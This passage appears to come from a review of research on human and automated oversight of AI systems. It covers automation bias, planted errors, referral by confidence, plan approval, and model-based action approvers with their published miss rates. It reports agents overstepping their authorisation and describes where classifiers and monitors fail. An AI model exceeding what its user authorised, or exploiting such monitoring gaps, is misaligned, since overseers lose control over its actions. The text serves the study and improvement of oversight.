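Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A second group had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither.

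People who answered the assumption questions judged the drafts more accurately than those who answered the what-if questions, and accepted fewer of the faulty ones. The what-if group had the worst results of any group, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, but it worked no better than one kind alone, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its reviewers would probably have picked the wrong one.

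The paper's appendix seems to contradict its main results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumption group, 52% for the group with no questions and 58% for the what-if group. It also shows people doing better on the faulty drafts, although they did worse on them in the raw results. The most likely explanation is that the analysis estimated how often people were wrong and labelled the result as accuracy. Reversing the labels gives 67%, 48% and 42%, which matches the order in the raw results. The assumption questions would then look quite useful, but the appendix also reports conflicting significance tests for their advantage over no questions. For now, the experiment is stronger evidence that the wording of a prompt matters than that prompting works.

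The study by Ghosh and colleagues offers some evidence against the objection that forced reflection makes people reject good work. People in all three question groups rejected error-free drafts slightly less often than those who answered no questions, though the differences could be due to chance. The questions also did not significantly increase the overall workload that participants reported. However, the researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, and only 45 finished in the assumption group, compared with 60 in the group with no questions. If impatient people were more likely to drop out of the assumption group, those who stayed may have been unusually careful.

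### What EU law requires, and whether awareness is enough

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and failures
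- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act itself calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate.

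Under Article 113 of the Act as published in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those that are part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Organisations can find their current deadline in the Act as amended, since the dates in the 2024 text may be out of date.

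Reviewers can know about automation bias and still show it. Skitka's students, the radiologists who watched a video about AI's weaknesses, and the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were all warned, but often accepted wrong output anyway. The best evidence that awareness alone can help is Skitka's second experiment, where teaching students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

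### Practising with failures

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that an aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. Twenty-four people operated a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. All were told in training that the aid could be wrong, but only half encountered wrong diagnoses while they practised. The experimenters then recorded how thoroughly people checked each diagnosis, measured as the share of the necessary information they looked at.

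Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but still not everything they needed to. Those who later accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least. With only 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that practice with failures increases checking than that it prevents errors. It was also too short to show whether the effect lasts through months of work with a system that is nearly always right.

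An employer could run this kind of training with old mistakes from its own AI system. This would mainly take reviewers' time. The training could backfire if it includes far more failures than the job does, because reviewers might start to distrust a good system. Trainers could avoid this by telling reviewers the true error rate and including enough correct outputs to test whether they have learned to tell them from mistakes.

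### Holding reviewers accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their performance on a simulated flight task with a fallible aid. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. Judging reviewers by how many outputs they clear may therefore make them no more vigilant than not holding them accountable at all.

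The same researchers found no such benefit for professional pilots, perhaps because their profession already made them feel accountable. If so, holding reviewers accountable would help most where they feel that nobody will notice what they approve. A bonus for catching planted errors would serve a similar purpose.

Accountability can also make reviewers defensive, as with the two radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study who would follow up doubtful marks for legal reasons. To avoid this, an employer would have to examine cases where reviewers wrongly agreed with the AI as well as those where they wrongly overruled it, and judge the reviewers on the evidence they had at the time.

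### Rotation and audits of long approval runs

Airport screeners usually move to another position after about 20 minutes at the X-ray screen. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security-screening research centre, describes a study of planted images in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, includes an experiment on breaks during an hour of screening and a four-month field study of time on task. This research concerns fatigue within a shift, which rotation interrupts by giving people different work.

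To prevent habituation over weeks or months, Yu and colleagues recommend another kind of rotation for code review, in which no one person reviews too large a share of an agent's work. They also recommend that a second person inspect the work when a reviewer has approved many changes in a row. They tested neither proposal, and there seems to be no published experiment on either with people who review AI output. Rotation could even do harm if reviewers move between projects too often to learn the code well enough to notice subtle faults. A company could test rotation by introducing it in a random half of its teams and planting the same errors in every team's work.

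A long run of approvals also becomes weaker evidence of inattention as a system improves. If 97% of outputs deserve approval, a reviewer who never makes a mistake has a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row (0.97⁵⁰). If 99.5% deserve it, her chance is 78%. An auditor who flagged every run of 50 would suspect more good reviewers as the system improved.

Re-examining the 50 approved outputs would be a weak test of whether the reviewer read them. If 0.5% of outputs contain errors, there is a 78% chance that none of the 50 do, and a reviewer who read nothing would then pass the audit. Planting ten errors among the next few hundred outputs would make it much harder for her to pass without reading them.

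## Changing what people are asked to check

Planted errors and forced reflection are meant to make reviewers more careful in each review. Organisations can also accept that reviewers have limited attention and change what they ask them to check.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In *selective referral*, a system handles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Confidence here is a score attached to each output, estimating how likely it is to be right. Suppose a system decides 10,000 insurance claims a month, and the insurer has enough reviewers for 1,000 of them:

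| | Claims | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, accepted unread | 9,000 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Unsure, sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 290 | 140 | 150 |

One in five of the claims reviewers now check is wrong, instead of one in 34, so checking is more worthwhile and errors should be easier to spot. If the insurer spread the same reviewers over all 10,000 claims, they would have a tenth of the time for each, and they would catch more errors than they do now only if their detection rate stayed above 48%.

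The design's weakness is that reviewers never see the 90 confident errors. If that number tripled to 270, the reviewers' records would look the same.

To find out about these errors, the insurer has to check a random sample of accepted claims. Experts who carefully checked 300 of the 9,000 would expect to find about three errors. Finding three would suggest about 90 in total, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 260. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, they would need to check about 770 claims before the change and another 770 after it. If ordinary reviewers do this work, the insurer should mix the sampled claims with the referred ones, because reviewers may look less closely when they know the system was confident.

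Sampling becomes more important as the system improves. Suppose the next version is confident about 9,800 claims, of which 49 are wrong, and unsure about 200, of which 40 are wrong. Total errors fall from 290 to 89, but the share that no reviewer sees rises from 31% to 55%.

Yan measured a similar weakness in a language model that labelled software tools by what they could do, such as deleting files or spending money. When Yan simulated a rule against one kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule covered. Sending its low-confidence labels to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model had made most of its mistakes with high confidence. Needless interruptions rose from 4% to 7%.

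### What people can add to a stronger AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of referral. *Complementarity* means that people and an AI together do better than either alone. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of expert knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning over long texts, and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, at least three per question, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. The main comparison used the people's majority answer and the AI's majority answer to each question. The researchers left out one test on which the AI was almost always right, tuned their referral rules on 40% of the remaining questions, and tried the rules on the other 952.

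People scored 49.9% and the AI scored 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. Because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, even a perfect rule would have scored only about 78%. The rules fell well short of that because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tests, its confidence was unrelated to whether its answer was correct.

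Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. In the first, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the latter increase was not statistically significant.

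The researchers blame overreliance. Some participants used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions, and people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. But on average, people did not get worse on the questions the AI got wrong, unlike doctors in several of the medical experiments. The AI also got only about 46 questions right and 76 wrong, so the difference between the two gains is uncertain.

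In the second method, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered the roughly 20% on which the AI was least confident, and the AI combined all the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science, though each figure is based on few questions. The method did not help at all with detecting deception, because the AI split up the wrong problem. It turned a conversation about gardening into a set of gardening questions, so nobody had to judge whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

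That failure matters for oversight because people's errors differed most from the AI's on deception. People were better at noticing manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. An organisation might therefore do better to refer cases by type than by confidence. However, the participants were not experts, who might have added more. GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger AI would probably leave fewer errors for people to correct.

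### Approving a plan instead of each action

Another option is to have people make one large decision instead of many small ones, as users of Claude Code do when they edit or approve the agent's plan. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* argues that this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to use their judgment. Users reject far more plans than single actions, though in some cases they have probably just changed their minds.

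Plan approval seems to address a weakness of approving one action at a time. Hossain and colleagues distinguish *local* violations, which a reviewer can recognise from the requested action alone, from *cumulative* ones, which she can recognise only by connecting the action with earlier steps. The agent that tried to send raw invoice data to an auditor was about to commit a cumulative violation.

A plan would not have revealed the problem either. It would presumably have listed reconciling the invoices and sending the auditor the totals, which is what the user wanted. The agent went wrong later, after reading a supplier's note. An agent writes its plan before it has read all the files or met the obstacles that will affect its actions, and a step such as "clean up the project" may not specify which files it will delete. *From Plan to Action* (2026) analyses runs in which coding agents violated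 a standard plan for fixing software. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. The user then judges completed changes rather than proposed actions. This works for files, because the agent can edit a copy that the user later accepts or discards, but the user still has to approve payments and emails beforehand.

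For those actions, a prompt can state the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of prompt, and participants spent a median of 33 seconds on each one, compared with 16 seconds on a short description. But when a violation depended on a connection across several steps, participants still approved 7 of 30 harmful requests, the same number as with a plain log of events.

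### Letting a model approve most actions

Companies can also have a model make most of the decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the user's project without further checks. A language model called a *classifier* decides whether to allow most other actions, including shell commands. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

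In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in the company's own work. The second comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The second stage greatly reduces needless interruptions but lets through more of the actions that the classifier is meant to stop. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

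Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreaching. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 overreaching ones and about 40 harmless ones. About five in six blocks would be false alarms, so a person whose only job was to review the blocks might get used to overturning them.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have required 720 prompts instead of three. In a test, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

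### Who checks the approver

Users cannot judge such an approver from the few cases it refers to them, because it allows the harmful actions it misses without asking them. The companies that build approvers do much of the checking themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI tracks how often users override the approver's decisions and has people and AI systems search for its weaknesses. They also say the approver offers no guarantee of security and is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

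Anthropic also strengthened the classifier using some tests shared by Apollo Research, the organisation that planted failures in agents' records. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns that the tests were deliberately hostile, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Willison has called for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

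An academic comparison suggests that approvers should examine what a command does instead of how it is worded. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an approver that first runs each command in an isolated environment, reviews the effects, and then keeps or undoes them. Wu and colleagues compared it with six existing systems, including auto mode, on tasks where an agent could easily cause harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with their approver and in 15% to 21% with the others. On a second set of tasks, where the commands looked harmless, the rates were 7.8% with their approver and 35% to 94% with the others. Their approver also blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks that were in fact harmless. However, Wu and colleagues built the second set themselves, and their method cannot undo anything that has left the isolated environment, so they disabled the environment's network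 access.

A company could also have people review a random sample of the actions its approver allowed, with full information and no time pressure. If harmful actions are very rare, the sample will probably include none, so the company would also need to plant failures. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

### Critics, second readers and debate

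An AI can also help reviewers by pointing out possible errors and leaving the decision to them. OpenAI designed its AI code reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, so that developers would trust it. It measures the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth showing if it is more than about 21% likely to be correct. But a reviewer should not take the absence of comments as proof that the code has no bugs, especially when the developer has tuned the critic to make fewer comments. If she does, she may miss bugs just as the radiologists missed cancers in unmarked mammograms.

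Critics that summarise an agent's work have a similar weakness. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the statements of consequences were all correct, but a program they tested for generating such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on the program would have had no warning of the others. It can at least report that evidence is missing, instead of treating the action as safe. Hossain and colleagues also cite a study of an interface that helped people find errors in agents' records faster but gave them false confidence.

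A second AI reader with the power to overrule the first can do more harm than good. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) had two small language models decide whether to keep or replace another system's proposals. Mistral-Small-24B repaired 47 of the 48 proposals that violated a requirement, but it also spoiled all 48 correct ones. Qwen3-8B repaired only 27 of the 48 violations but kept all 48 correct proposals. If 5% of 1,000 proposals were violations and the rest were correct, Mistral-Small-24B would repair about 49 and spoil 950, while Qwen3-8B would repair about 28 and spoil none. The instructions also mattered, since Qwen3-8B had kept only about 19% of the correct proposals when it was asked for a recommendation and keeping the proposal was not listed as a choice.

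In *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a person judges between them, in the hope that she will recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if she could not have found it herself. Xu and colleagues call debate a prominent proposal for letting less capable people supervise more capable AI, but say that empirical tests remain limited. In their own experiment, which resembled a debate without rebuttals, people given two suggested answers tended to settle on the first. The quiz players also struggled when one of two AI agents agreed with their mistake. The quiz experiment also lacked rebuttals, which might have helped in both cases.

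### How often people should decide

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that people must keep control over what agents do. A request such as "fix this bug" does not specify which risks the user accepts, and even a perfect model cannot know what the user has not told it. A model that judges another model may also be vulnerable to the same manipulation. The paper also reports that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source systems it examined asked for approval during the work, and that none relied on a model to check actions against the user's request. This evidence is already dated, because the survey covers systems only up to April 2026 and in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. Mitchell and colleagues cite the loss of skill that Bainbridge described as another reason for keeping people involved.

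*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* proposes asking users only about risky actions, and settling ambiguities before the work starts, while users are already thinking about the task. It cites browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers made them clearer and less frequent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain". The alternatives it lists include reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people redirect an agent partway through a task.

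The results from Hossain and colleagues can be used to estimate when fewer, better-informed decisions would protect people more. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions, one of them harmful. If a user reads a short description of each at 16 seconds apiece, the review takes about 11 minutes and she has a 45% chance of rejecting the harmful one. If a screening model instead refers only ten actions to her, each with a statement of its consequences, the review takes less than six minutes at 33 seconds apiece, and she has a 76% chance of rejecting the harmful action if it is among the ten. Screening therefore catches more harm as long as the model refers more than 59% of harmful actions. With a model that missed 17% of them, the overall chance of stopping the harmful action would be 63%. The advantage could be larger in long sessions, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected fewer dangerous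 commands after many prompts.

Yan provides evidence that showing people fewer prompts is not enough by itself. One group of 35 people set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They faced an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

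Setting the rules may have made people feel already protected, though Yan did not test this. Some people in this group joined after random assignment had ended. The group felt about as much in control as the other groups did. The prompts also described each action the same way for every group, so people with fewer decisions to make had no more information about each one.
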